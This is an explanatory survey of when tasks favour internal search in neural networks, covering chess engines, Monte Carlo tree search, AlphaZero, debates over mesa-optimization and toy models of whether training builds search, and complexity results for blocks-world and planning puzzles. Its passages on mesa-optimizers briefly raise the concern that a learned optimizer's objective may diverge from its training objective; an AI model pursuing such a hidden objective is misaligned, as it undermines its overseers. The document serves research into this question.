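# When does a task favour internal search? Problem structure, other agents, solution quality and the cost of thinking

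## What internal search is and which features of a task are said to favour it

Internal search is computation inside a trained system that represents several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to determine the output. The alternative is to act on learned rules. For example, a chess player who takes an undefended queen on sight is applying a rule, while one who works out what would follow from three different captures before picking one is searching. Both methods may lead to the same move, but searching takes more time and effort because the player has to work out positions that aren't on the board. That extra work is worthwhile on some tasks and wasted on others.

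Researchers have suggested that whether a task favours internal search might depend on how far ahead one must look to choose the right step, whether other searching agents must be predicted, whether any solution will do or only a good one, how much computation is available at each step, and whether a little search already helps. Most of these suggestions began as informal remarks, and the people who make them do not always mean the same thing by "search".

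### Search and evaluation in a chess program

Chess programs keep the two methods in separate parts. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the classic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. This design has a search function, which plays moves forward from the current position, and an evaluation function, which scores the positions where the search stops. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts.

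The evaluation function in such a program is a heuristic. A heuristic is a rule, written or learned, that maps features of a situation to an action or an estimate without examining consequences, such as "a rook is worth five pawns". A function that estimates how good a situation is, used to judge positions where the program stops looking ahead, is also called a value function. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that an agent follows, however the agent arrives at it. Look-ahead means working out what follows from an action before taking it, and search means looking ahead along more than one line and comparing the results.

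Minimax, the older kind of chess search, assumes that each side picks its best move. It tries every move because, as Plaat explains, a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. The number of lines to search grows quickly. With thirty legal moves at each turn, two moves by each side produce 810,000 lines.

Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, deliberately leaves most lines unexamined. It grows a tree of future positions one piece at a time, and *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of its applications, divides each round into four phases. The program walks down the existing tree from the current position, choosing a move at each step (selection). At the edge of the tree it adds new positions (expansion), estimates how good they are (evaluation), and passes the estimates back up to every position on the path (backpropagation). A common rule for the selection phase picks the move *a*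 in position *s* with the highest value of

W(s,a)/N(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s)/N(s,a))

where W counts the wins found so far through that move, N(s,a) counts how often the program has tried it, N(s) counts visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first part rewards moves that have done well and the second rewards moves that the program has hardly tried. Take c as 1. A move with 60 wins in 100 trials scores about 0.82, while a move with 2 wins in 4 scores about 1.58, so the neglected move gets the next trial. After thousands of rounds most of the visits have gone to the moves that held up.

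*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines this procedure with a neural network. The network takes in a board position and outputs a policy, **p**, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, *v*, which is a single number for the expected result. The tree search uses the policy to decide which moves to examine and the value to judge the positions it reaches. With that guidance, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the champion program of the time, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

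AlphaZero's training also shows what amortisation is: spending computation in training so that a single cheap pass later approximates the result of a search. The program plays itself, searching before every move, and then adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the actual result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), **π** gives the weight the search assigned to each move, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term matters most for this discussion because it moves the network's immediate guess towards the result of the slower search. The next search then starts from a better guess, and the cycle repeats.

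Beren Millidge generalises this contrast in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimisation computes an answer to each problem as it arises, while amortised optimisation learns a mapping from problems to answers and then applies it. A direct chess program needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, whereas an amortised one must first be trained on millions of games but can then choose moves with almost no computation.

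### Where the search takes place

AlphaZero uses external search. Its tree search runs in a loop that programmers wrote outside the network, and the loop calls the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Internal search would be a similar process within the network's own layers during a single call. Whether the network does this is a separate question.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) use "internal search" in a different sense. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, they trained a language model to write out a search tree as text, including moves and their scores, before it named its choice. They call this "internal" because no outside program steers the search. The model writes the candidates as text over many runs, so they need not exist inside any one run.

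A forward pass, one run of a network from input to output, goes through a fixed number of layers, so it has a fixed number of serial steps however difficult the question is. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) explains how this limits transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Information moves only upwards through the layers, and a layer cannot feed its result back into itself, so a procedure that needs more steps in a row than there are layers does not fit. Layers also do not share weights, so if a search has to apply the same evaluation at five successive depths, training must build that evaluation five times. Breadth is easier to achieve than depth because a wide layer can hold many candidates side by side. Recurrent networks run the same layers repeatedly, so they can reuse one evaluation and take more steps in a row. (The formal results on what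 fits into one pass are covered under language models.)

### What counts as search

Much of the writing on learned search starts from a definition in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. They add that this is "a property of its internal structure", so behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer did the optimizing. Similarly, a network might play excellent chess and still be a large collection of heuristics that training selected. If the network does search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, to distinguish it from the base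 optimizer, the training process that produced it. They are concerned that the two may have different objectives.

Abram Demski objected that this covers only half of what people call optimization. His 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* separates optimization processes into two clusters. A selection process can produce any member of a space of possibilities, get feedback on how good it is, and try another; only the final output counts. His example is simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a trial solution and keeps a record of what works. A control process follows one path and corrects it from feedback, without first comparing alternative paths. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles do this. Demski notes that a missile might even carry a simple model of where its target is going and compute its course from a formula, which would be look-ahead without search.

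A chess program belongs to both clusters. It is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by selection, comparing thousands that it never plays. Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a selection process inside it.

Demski acknowledges that the distinction between selection and control holds up poorly. As evaluating an option takes more computation, a selection process can try fewer options, until it has to commit to a single guess and has become a controller. A good search also has to decide which option to examine next, which is a control problem because it cannot recover the time each examination takes. The selection formula in Monte Carlo tree search is a small controller of this kind. Demski ends the essay "still somewhat confused", and nobody has since proposed a boundary that everyone accepts.

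Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth used "search" in different senses when they argued over whether training favours it. Vendrov means a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, and the more candidates it evaluates, the more search-like it is. Wentworth means general problem solving. *Searching for Search (old)*, a working draft by Nicholas Kees, then at the AI alignment company Conjecture, quotes him as saying that a general search process takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. For Wentworth, listing actions and checking their consequences is only the brute-force version. People planning a trip to the shops, for example, find a free hour in the calendar and then choose a shop near where they will be, without listing a hundred possible trips.

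The two usages classify some real cases differently. The shopper is a clear example of a searcher in Wentworth's sense but hardly counts as one in Vendrov's. A network that compares three lines of play but can pursue only checkmate is searching in Vendrov's sense but is too specialised to qualify under Wentworth's. Vendrov also complained that Wentworth's wording covers Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method that solves systems of linear equations directly, without trying any wrong answers.

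Vendrov's sense is more useful for experiments, since an investigator can look for several candidates and a comparison between them, whereas "solves problems generally" only describes behaviour. But it should allow for candidates that are not complete solutions, as NicholasKees and janus point out. A chess player often searches over threats that any acceptable plan must answer, and a network that did this might never represent two whole lines of play at once. An investigator who looked only for rival sequences of moves would miss this kind of search.

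### A hill, a hash and a maze

Kees's draft calls a domain "searchy" if control processes do much worse there than selection processes, and it works through three cases.

The first is a hill with a single peak, laid out in squares. The climber knows the height of its own square and of the squares directly next to it, and stepping to the highest neighbour always leads to the top. Suppose the grid measures 1,024 squares by 1,024 and the ground rises evenly towards the peak. The longest climb, from corner to corner, takes 2,046 steps. Reading four heights at each step makes roughly 8,000 readings, on a map of more than a million squares. The climber never compares routes and can ignore nearly all of the map, because the slope where it stands shows which way the peak lies.

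A cryptographic hash is the opposite extreme. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, and changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole string. In some digital currencies, participants must find an input whose hash begins with a given number of zeros. For twenty zeros, each guess has a one in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chance of success, so the task takes on the order of a million guesses. The result of one guess, even one that yields nineteen zeros, doesn't help in choosing the next.

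NicholasKees and janus suggest comparing the two by where their bits of optimization come from. Picking one solution out of 2ᴺ candidates amounts to N bits of optimization. The grid has 2²⁰ squares, so the hill and the hash both require 20 bits. The shape of the ground supplies nearly all of these bits on the hill, but trial and error has to supply all of them for the hash.

Kees calls the hash the searchiest domain possible. That is right in the sense that only search would work, but the hash is a poor guide to where a network would learn to search, because a system with room for a hundred trials would succeed only about once in 10,000 attempts, however cleverly it chose the trials.

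Mazes, like most tasks of interest, lie in between. A maze has plenty of structure, but one can rarely tell from the first few steps down a passage whether it leads out. How far one must look depends on the maze. Suppose every junction offers two onward passages, one right and one wrong, and every wrong turning reaches a dead end within three junctions, however the walker continues. A walker who looks only one junction ahead learns nothing when both passages lead to another junction. A walker who looks three ahead sees that every branch of the wrong passage ends while the right one still has an open way on. This walker always chooses correctly and has to check at most 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 passages at each junction.

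How far ahead the walker must search depends on how long a mistake can stay hidden, not on the length of the maze. With a hundred junctions between entrance and exit, the walker checks at most 1,400 passages in all, whereas the number of ways to choose left or right a hundred times has thirty-one digits.

Even here, a lookup table could replace search. If each of the 14 passages is either open or blocked, the view from a junction can take at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 forms, and a table with an entry for each would give the right turning every time without tracing any passage. A network might learn this table, or a compressed version of it, and would then behave exactly like a searcher in mazes of this kind.

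### Kees's list of "searchy" domains

After the examples, Kees lists further ways in which a domain can be searchy. The list is useful because it brings together features that later research has studied one by one, but it carries little authority. Its four finished entries are conjectures of a sentence or two each, with no experiment behind them, and a fifth, "Explicit search space", contains only the word TODO. A note at the top of the draft says it has become "a bit chaotic" and announces a new document. When NicholasKees and janus published their post under the same title in November 2022, they left the list out and kept only a passing recommendation to train transformers on "searchy" data such as mazes and chess games.

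The first feature said to favour internal search is a multi-agent environment. A system that must predict others that are themselves searching may have to search too. In chess, for example, whether a move is good depends on the opponent's best reply, and finding that reply is itself a search problem. But Kees writes only that search "might be necessary", and the caution is justified because predicting what a particular opponent will do differs from finding what the opponent should do. A weak player's habits may be easier to learn as rules than to derive by search.

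The second entry contrasts optimal with satisfactory solutions. A random walk will get out of any maze eventually, but it is very unlikely to take the shortest route, and confirming that a route is the shortest requires ruling out the others. Accepting any solution that meets a threshold, which economists call satisficing, makes this unnecessary. Kees adds that opponents make a domain favour search more, since they punish second-rate moves. But the distinction doesn't explain why the hash task needs search, since any input whose hash has twenty leading zeros will do and none is better than another. The task still needs a million trials because acceptable inputs are so rare. The rarity of good-enough answers may be the more basic feature.

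Limited time to think weighs against search. Search takes computation, so the less computation a system has at each step, the stronger the case for a control process that needs little of it. For a transformer that must answer in one forward pass, the amount of computation is fixed before the task begins.

The last entry is incremental advantage. A domain is said to favour search more strongly if a little search is noticeably better than none. Kees thinks chess has this feature because searching to any depth is better than not searching. He left the example of a domain without it blank, but the maze can serve as one. Suppose every wrong turning stays open for exactly two junctions and closes at the third. Looking one or two junctions ahead is then useless, while looking three ahead solves the maze.

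Millidge adds that planning by direct search has done well in narrow, known domains such as board games, but has struggled where each step offers a huge number of actions, where chance plays a large part, or where the agent cannot see the full situation. A task can therefore reward foresight and still be poorly suited to search, because the search tree has too many branches or they are too uncertain to be worth following. He also thought the gap was closing, mostly through hybrids such as AlphaZero, in which a learned policy and value function guide the planner.

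### Three separate questions

Among Kees's entries, other agents and the demand for quality bear on whether search improves results. Incremental advantage bears mainly on whether training would produce search, because training adjusts a network in small steps, and if a partly built search brings no gain, nothing directs those steps towards completing it. Time to think bears on both. None of the entries is evidence that any actual network searches.

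Whether search helps is the easiest of the three to test, because an experimenter can add search from outside and count wins. Schultz and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to control their language model, which reached grandmaster strength at chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. It was clearly stronger than the same model without search, so search helps in chess even when the network already plays well. This result is not evidence about what the network computes when it answers alone.

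Whether training would produce search also depends on the network and on whether methods that need less computation would work. Search is the only way to solve the hash puzzle, but no training could fit a million serial trials into a forward pass. In the three-junction maze, either a search or a lookup table would fit, and the usefulness of looking ahead does not determine which one training would produce. The arguments about that concern simplicity, speed and the variety of problems in the training data.

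Finding search in a network requires examining its internal activity, and the standard of proof has been rising. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a feature from that activity. NicholasKees and janus warned in 2022 that a probe for "king safety" in a chess network might actually be detecting the number of pieces on the board, and that even a genuine feature might play no part in choosing the move. Recent work on language models therefore looks for causal evidence. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that a probe can detect from sites that causally shape later output, and in its tests only one model, Gemma-3-27B, formed such a site at a line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later and to produce a context into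 which the word fits.

Both conditions concern planning, and a network could meet them while considering only one plan. Search also requires comparing alternatives. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) comes closer to showing such a comparison, in a recurrent network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's internal activity extends paths forward from a box and backward from a target, and when two paths compete, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one.

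## Arguments about whether training would build search into a network

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. These changes can tune rules that give good actions directly, or build a procedure that works out good actions each time the network runs. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues asked when building such a procedure would be the better use of training, and much of the later argument about learned search responds to their answer.

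### A budget of bits

They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in contention. Suppose training has P_total bits to spend, and a task has N instances, each of which needs a different policy. If training spends everything on tuning, that effort has to cover all the instances, so each gets P_total/N. Alternatively, training can produce an algorithm that does P bits of optimization of its own on whichever instance it meets. Finding such an algorithm costs f(P) bits, and the rest of the budget goes on tuning. Each instance then receives

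(P_total − f(P))/N + P

bits in all, and the model assumes that training picks the P that makes this total largest. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second does not, because the algorithm can devote all its effort to the instance in front of it.

Some invented numbers show how the trade works. Let P_total be 1,000 and let each bit of search cost 50 bits of training, so that f(P) = 50P. Let the network have room for at most 10 bits of search, which by trial and error would mean comparing about a thousand candidates. Each instance then receives the following number of bits:

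| Instances (N) | Tuning alone | Ten bits of search, the rest on tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 |

The methods tie at N = 50 because each bit of search takes 50 bits of the training budget. Adding one bit of search takes 50/N bits of tuning away from each instance and gives each instance one bit back. The size of the budget doesn't change this. With 10,000 bits of training, the tie would still come at N = 50, at 200 bits per instance. So in this model a longer training run doesn't make search more attractive, although it may provide enough bits to build a search that a shorter run couldn't.

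If each extra bit of search requires more than the last, the best choice may be a mixture. With f(P) = 5P², ten bits still require 500, but at N = 50 the best choice is for training to build in only five. These require 125 and leave each instance with 17.5 + 5 = 22.5 bits.

The formula also sets no limit on how much optimization is useful, whereas real tasks need only so much. Suppose every instance needs 20 bits, as the hill and the hash did. At N = 10, both methods supply more than enough, so the model gives no reason to prefer either. At N = 1,000, both fall short. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search is unnecessary there. They also suggest that keeping a system's tasks narrow might make learned search less likely.

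### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that each instance needs a completely different policy. Chess has more positions than any network could store, but the advice to keep the king safe helps in many of them, so the model's N is well below the number of positions, though it is hard to say by how much. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, since one can divide the same environment into instances at several levels.

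The model also assumes that building a search takes about the same effort whatever the task, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues presented the argument on an online forum in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader called this assumption "blatantly false". The reader argued that a practical searcher needs knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work that training has already done. For example, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions is hard in general but easy if no condition involves more than two variables, and a good searcher would exploit that. One of the authors conceded that the effort varies with the environment, but thought that the amount of optimization a task needs varies more. The concession matters because search would never catch up with tuning if the effort needed per bit rose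 in proportion to N, from 50 at ten instances to 5,000 at a thousand.

Another reader objected that search generalises well only if the searcher can tell what its options are, what they lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero could do this because its programmers gave it the rules of the game. In the video games Dota and StarCraft, where the rules are much harder to write down, the leading programs of 2019 did not use tree search, and most of the optimisation happened during training.

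In the same discussion, one reader claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, and another replied with a game. Two players take turns to add A or B to a string, and a hash function scrambles the result after each turn. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides who wins. If the game always starts from an empty string, there are only 1,023 positions in which a player has to move, so a network could memorise the right reply to each. If it starts from a random string, the number of possible positions is astronomically large and no position resembles another, so a network would have to work through the hashes to play well. The first reader then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks but admitted to having no definition of the word.

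### A short program in place of a long list

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training might favour search because search is compact. Training methods tend to favour simple algorithms over complex ones that do equally well, and a simple search can replace a very complicated policy. Suppose the training data contain a single maze. A network could store the way out as a list of turns, using one bit for each left-or-right junction. A program that can solve any maze has a fixed length, say 2,000 bits. For a maze with 500 junctions the list is shorter, but for one with 10,000 junctions the program is a fifth as long as the list. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze.

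NicholasKees and janus give a similar example from chess. A program that looks ahead could in principle reproduce an entire book of openings while being much shorter than the book, though it would take longer to run.

The compression argument supports general methods, and search only where no simpler general method works. For example, the rule "keep one hand on the wall" is a short program that leads out of any maze whose walls are all connected, but it is a control process rather than a search.

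Ivan Vendrov raised a different objection to the simplicity argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). The usual measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is roughly the length of the shortest program that does the job, however long that program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort a list of ten items.

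Human programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Vendrov describes gradient descent, by contrast, as tuning a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, to get the best approximate answer. Any computation used to generate and compare candidates is unavailable for running a better direct policy. He thinks gradient descent selects for short programs too weakly, if at all, to make up for this loss.

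Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as mazes that change at random between episodes. No shortcut does well there, so a network that searches loses little or no performance, and a mild preference for simplicity could be enough to favour search. Hubinger and colleagues nearly agree with him on this case, since randomly changing mazes also have a large N and leave little for tuning to improve. They disagree mainly about tasks that are full of regularities, as most tasks are. Vendrov's argument also allows for control processes, which he thinks gradient descent might select for.

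### Heuristics that serve many goals

John Wentworth replied two days later in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), arguing that people who think search takes too much computation are picturing a brute-force listing of plans. An efficient searcher uses heuristics to avoid most of that work, and some methods of producing heuristics are themselves very general.

Wentworth's main example is problem relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using the answer as a guide to the full problem. If a searcher ignores the walls of a maze, the distance to the exit is a straight line, and it can first explore the directions that shorten that line. On an open grid with the goal ten squares due east, a search that spreads evenly in all directions may examine 181 squares before reaching the goal, while one guided by straight-line distance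 examines only the 11 squares on the direct route. The saving is smaller in a maze with many walls, but the same guide works for any destination. Wentworth concludes that heuristics tend to depend on the environment and much less on the goal. One set of learned heuristics could therefore support searches for many goals.

He adds that search problems break up into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle. A routine that accepts any start and destination can solve all these smaller problems, so a compact system would have one general routine instead of many special ones.

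Vendrov agreed that the point about heuristics was a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding method that uses heuristic estimates to decide where to look next. He accepted the point about subproblems only for recurrent networks, since a transformer cannot send a subproblem back through the same layers.

Vendrov did not change his mind about compression. He argued that gradient descent tends to find weights with a small sum of squares, the quantity in the last term of AlphaZero's loss, and that such weights need not have a short description. A network with one weight of 10 and 99 weights of zero can be described in one line, but its sum of squares is 100. A hundred unrelated weights of around 0.1 take far longer to describe, but their squares add up to about 1. Lucius Bushnaq replied that favouring a small sum of squares might be roughly equivalent to favouring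 a short description. He had mathematics suggesting that networks with fewer independent internal features occupy broader regions of low loss, which training is more likely to hit, though part of the case was still informal. Vendrov said that such an equivalence would be a crux for him.

Another commenter, Leon Lang, asked whether Wentworth had only hidden the step of listing candidates, not removed it. For example, a computer that shows a shopper the nearby shops has searched a database to find them. Wentworth answered that generating and testing candidates is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is making it small. If he is right, a trained network might compare only a handful of options for one part of a plan, and investigators could easily mistake those comparisons for ordinary heuristics.

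### Why a half-built search has to pay

Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, whereas the arguments so far treat training as though it could choose among finished algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty of getting to a particular algorithm in this way its reachability. For gradient descent to reach a search algorithm, performance must improve at nearly every step along some path to it. They warn that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all.

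The budget of bits shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are again 1,000 instances, but search yields nothing until training has put the full 500 bits into it, and then yields all ten bits at once. The finished search gives each instance 10.5 bits, against 1 bit from tuning alone. Until then, each instance's total falls from 1 bit towards 0.5, because the bits put into search are taken from tuning and yield nothing. A process that accepts only improvements would therefore never start building the search.

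To look even one step ahead, a network has to represent more than one action, work out what each leads to, rate the results, and let the ratings decide its output. Each of these abilities is of little use for search without the others, but some may be useful for other reasons. AlphaZero's network, for instance, is trained to estimate who is winning, so it would already have a way of rating positions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that machinery for predicting people, who often search, might also be reusable for search.

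This is why incremental advantage matters for training. In chess, noticing that the opponent can capture the piece one is about to move prevents many losses, and looking a move further prevents more, so each small extension of the search can lower the training loss. In the maze whose wrong turnings all close at the third junction, a circuit that looks only one or two junctions ahead would not lower the loss, so gradient descent would not favour it. A more varied training set could supply the missing steps. If some wrong turnings closed at the first junction and others at the second, looking one junction ahead would help a little, and looking two ahead would help more.

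### How the design of the network changes the price

Hubinger and colleagues expect a network's architecture to strongly affect whether it learns to search. Most of the factors they discuss can be read as changes to f(P) or to the limit on P.

Search uses less of the budget in a network whose layers share weights. Such a network has fewer numbers to set, which favours compact algorithms, and it has to learn an evaluation only once. If a search five levels deep used five times as much of the budget without sharing, each bit in the example would take 250 units instead of 50. Search would then be worthwhile only with more than 250 instances, and a budget of 1,000 units would cover only four bits of it.

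Recurrence brings the same saving. Together with memory, it also raises the limit on P, because the network can store intermediate results and continue from them at the next step. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches, but a smaller one gains more from compressing its policy because it has less space. Hubinger and colleagues list both effects without saying which is stronger.

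A penalty on running time should work against search, since training can avoid the penalty by working out heuristics in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Later in 2019, Evan Hubinger gave a reason to doubt this in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* Suppose a task consists of many learning problems, such as classifying images from a new set of labelled examples each time. A table of answers grows with every problem added, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so eventually the smallest circuit should be one that finds a policy for each problem as it runs. A critic replied that good heuristics for the particular problems might be smaller still, and that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the direct program. Hubinger's proof does not refute this objection, because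 it assumes that searching for a policy is the most efficient method for some set of tasks.

Ordinary training limits how long a network can compute but doesn't penalise it for using all of that time. A network with fifty layers that could solve its task in ten gets no reward for leaving the other forty idle, so using them for search is a disadvantage only if the network could use them better for something else.

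Giving a system an external search should reduce the benefit of an internal one, since the look-ahead is already available. AlphaZero complicates this because its training rewards the network for predicting the result of the tree search, and the network might do this by running a smaller search of its own. Vendrov expected that the network does no search. A commenter with a broader definition of search was certain that it does, and a co-author of the 2019 paper suspected that it does some.

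### From plausible arguments to trained networks

Arguments of this kind give the direction of an effect but not its size, which is why three informed people could disagree about AlphaZero's network. More varied tasks, shared weights and memory should all make learned search more likely, other things being equal. But the break-even point of 50 came from an invented figure, and a different figure could put it at 5 or at 5 million. Hubinger and colleagues made no stronger claim. They called their formula a toy model and deliberately offered theoretical considerations instead of examples.

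The arguments are more decisive against shortcuts in reasoning. The budget example, in which search needs 500 bits up front, is enough to show that training may fail to find a search even where search would perform best. Bogosort shows that the shortest program for a task may be one that no network could run. The objection that "search" is vague is harder to answer. *searching for searching for search* (2024) calls the attempt to find search in networks "conceptually fraught", perhaps to the point of not being worth pursuing.

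Experiments could test these predictions, for example by training one copy of a network on ten mazes and another on ten million, then inspecting both. Even a clear result might not generalise beyond the network tested. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which found path planning in a recurrent Sokoban network, warns that a transformer might learn a different algorithm for the same puzzle.

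The task's effect is easier to see when a learner writes its policy as explicit rules. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) describes a learner whose policies can include "choose" rules, which let them explore alternatives. Its policy for Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, has five rules, and its policy for Ferry, a puzzle about carrying cars by boat, has six. Neither policy contains a choose rule, but its policies for some other puzzles do. This fits the view that only some tasks call for search. But the learner proposes and revises whole sets of rules, so unlike gradient descent, it doesn't have to improve at almost every small step.

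## Proofs and measurements of how much looking ahead a problem requires

A policy can solve Blocksworld problems without exploring alternatives, as the five-rule policy showed, because reaching the goal is easy. Reaching it in the fewest moves is much harder. Many puzzles have this gap in difficulty between finding any solution and finding the best one, and researchers have studied it by analysing the puzzles themselves, without training a network.

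### Any solution and the shortest one

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, examined the best-known version of the puzzle. Cubical blocks stand on a table, singly or in towers, and the table has room for all of them. Each move transfers one block with nothing on top of it to the table or onto another clear block. The task is to turn a starting arrangement into one that meets the goal.

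Moving every block onto the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always works, but it can take far more moves than necessary. If a tower of ten blocks is correct except that the top block belongs on the table, one move is enough, but dismantling and rebuilding the tower takes 17. A better method leaves a block alone if it and everything beneath it are already in their final places. Every other block has to move at least once in any plan, and this method moves it at most twice, onto the table and then into position. The plan is therefore at most twice as long as the shortest one, and the planner never has to compare alternatives.

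Gupta and Nau's own method also saves moves by taking a block straight to its final place whenever it can. It has difficulty only when blocks stand in each other's way. Suppose A stands on B, C on D, and E on F, and the goal is to have A on D on F, and C on E on B. B and F are already in place, but none of the other four blocks can go straight to its final position. If the planner sets A aside on the table, E can go onto B, C onto E, D onto F and A onto D, for five moves in all. If it sets C aside first, A still covers B and E still covers F, so it has to set a second block aside and the plan takes six moves.

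Gupta and Nau call a group of blocks that obstruct each other in this way a deadlock. The shortest plan has one move for each misplaced block, plus one for each block that the planner has to set aside to break the deadlocks. In a small puzzle, the planner can easily try setting aside each candidate block and see which works best. In a large one, many deadlocks can overlap, and the block that breaks the most deadlocks now may not be in the smallest set that breaks them all.

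Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan in a blocks puzzle is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One of those other problems is to take a set of points joined by one-way arrows and find the fewest arrows to remove so that no loop remains. Gupta and Nau showed how to rewrite any instance of this problem as a blocks puzzle in which the loops become deadlocks.

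Planning researchers had mostly used the blocks world to illustrate a different difficulty, in which achieving one goal undoes another. In Sussman's anomaly, a famous example, C stands on A, B stands alone, and the goal is A on B on C. A planner that puts A on B first has to take A off again to get B onto C. The puzzle contains no deadlock, however, so the simple method solves it in three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The hard cases come from helpful side effects, because a planner looking for the shortest plan has to find the combination of moves whose side effects help most. In the six-block puzzle, for example, setting A aside helps resolve two different deadlocks.

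NP-hardness doesn't make every instance difficult. *Blocks World*, by Slaney and Thiébaux, presents a program that finds shortest plans and works well with up to about 150 blocks.

The 15 puzzle has a similar gap. A player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four board with one empty square to put them in order. In 1990, Ratner and Warmuth proved that deciding whether the puzzle can be solved within a given number of moves on an n-by-n board is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Demaine and Rudoy gave a shorter proof in *A simple proof that the (n²−1)-puzzle is hard* (2017).

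If any solution will do, a greedy method that puts the tiles in place one at a time is enough. Parberry (2015), in *The (n²−1)-Puzzle*, calculated that such a method takes about (8/3)n³ moves on average on an n × n board, and checked the figure on 10,000 random puzzles at each board size from 4 to 200. On a board 100 squares wide, that is about 2.7 million moves for 9,999 tiles, or roughly 270 moves per tile.

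### When finding any solution is hard

*Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (Helmert, 2006) analysed the test problems from the first four International Planning Competitions, where programs receive a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and have to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In most of these domains, but not all, finding some plan is much easier than finding the shortest one.

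In one domain, satellites must take a set of photographs. A greedy planner can handle each photograph separately by switching on an instrument, pointing the satellite at a calibration target, calibrating, pointing at the subject, taking the picture and switching the instrument off. This takes six actions per photograph. Every plan needs at least one action per photograph, so the greedy plan is at most six times as long as the shortest. Helmert thinks a better method could reduce this factor, but he proved that no fast method can bring it arbitrarily close to one unless fast methods also exist for NP-hard problems.

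When vehicles in a transport problem have unlimited fuel, a fast method can always find a plan if one exists. Helmert proved that finding any plan is NP-hard when fuel is limited. He suggests that a fuel limit in effect caps the plan's length, which makes finding any plan much like finding the best one. A task that accepts any valid solution can therefore still require search if few solutions are valid, as with the hash.

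A companion paper, *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006), covers some domains where finding any plan at all is hard. One is FreeCell, a solitaire card game. Another is moving aircraft around an airport while keeping them a safe distance apart on the taxiways. The airport problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. Even the shortest plan for it can be exponentially long.

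Helmert reports that the airport problem remains PSPACE-complete even when at most one action is possible at any moment. The planner then has no choices to make, and the only difficulty is following a forced sequence of moves to see where it ends. So a problem can require an enormous amount of look-ahead without offering any alternatives for a search to compare.

### Worst cases and typical cases

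These proofs describe how hard the worst instances become as a problem grows. They don't establish that the instances a system meets are hard, or even that a problem of one particular size is hard. The ordinary 15 puzzle, for example, has about ten trillion solvable arrangements, so in principle a table could hold the best move for each.

A proof that a problem is easy does not guarantee a usable method. Helmert proved that a program can find the shortest schedule in polynomial time for a competition domain in which machines paint, polish and drill objects. But for the kinds of goals the competition used, his algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^614,400. Even at n = 2, n^614,400 has about 185,000 digits.

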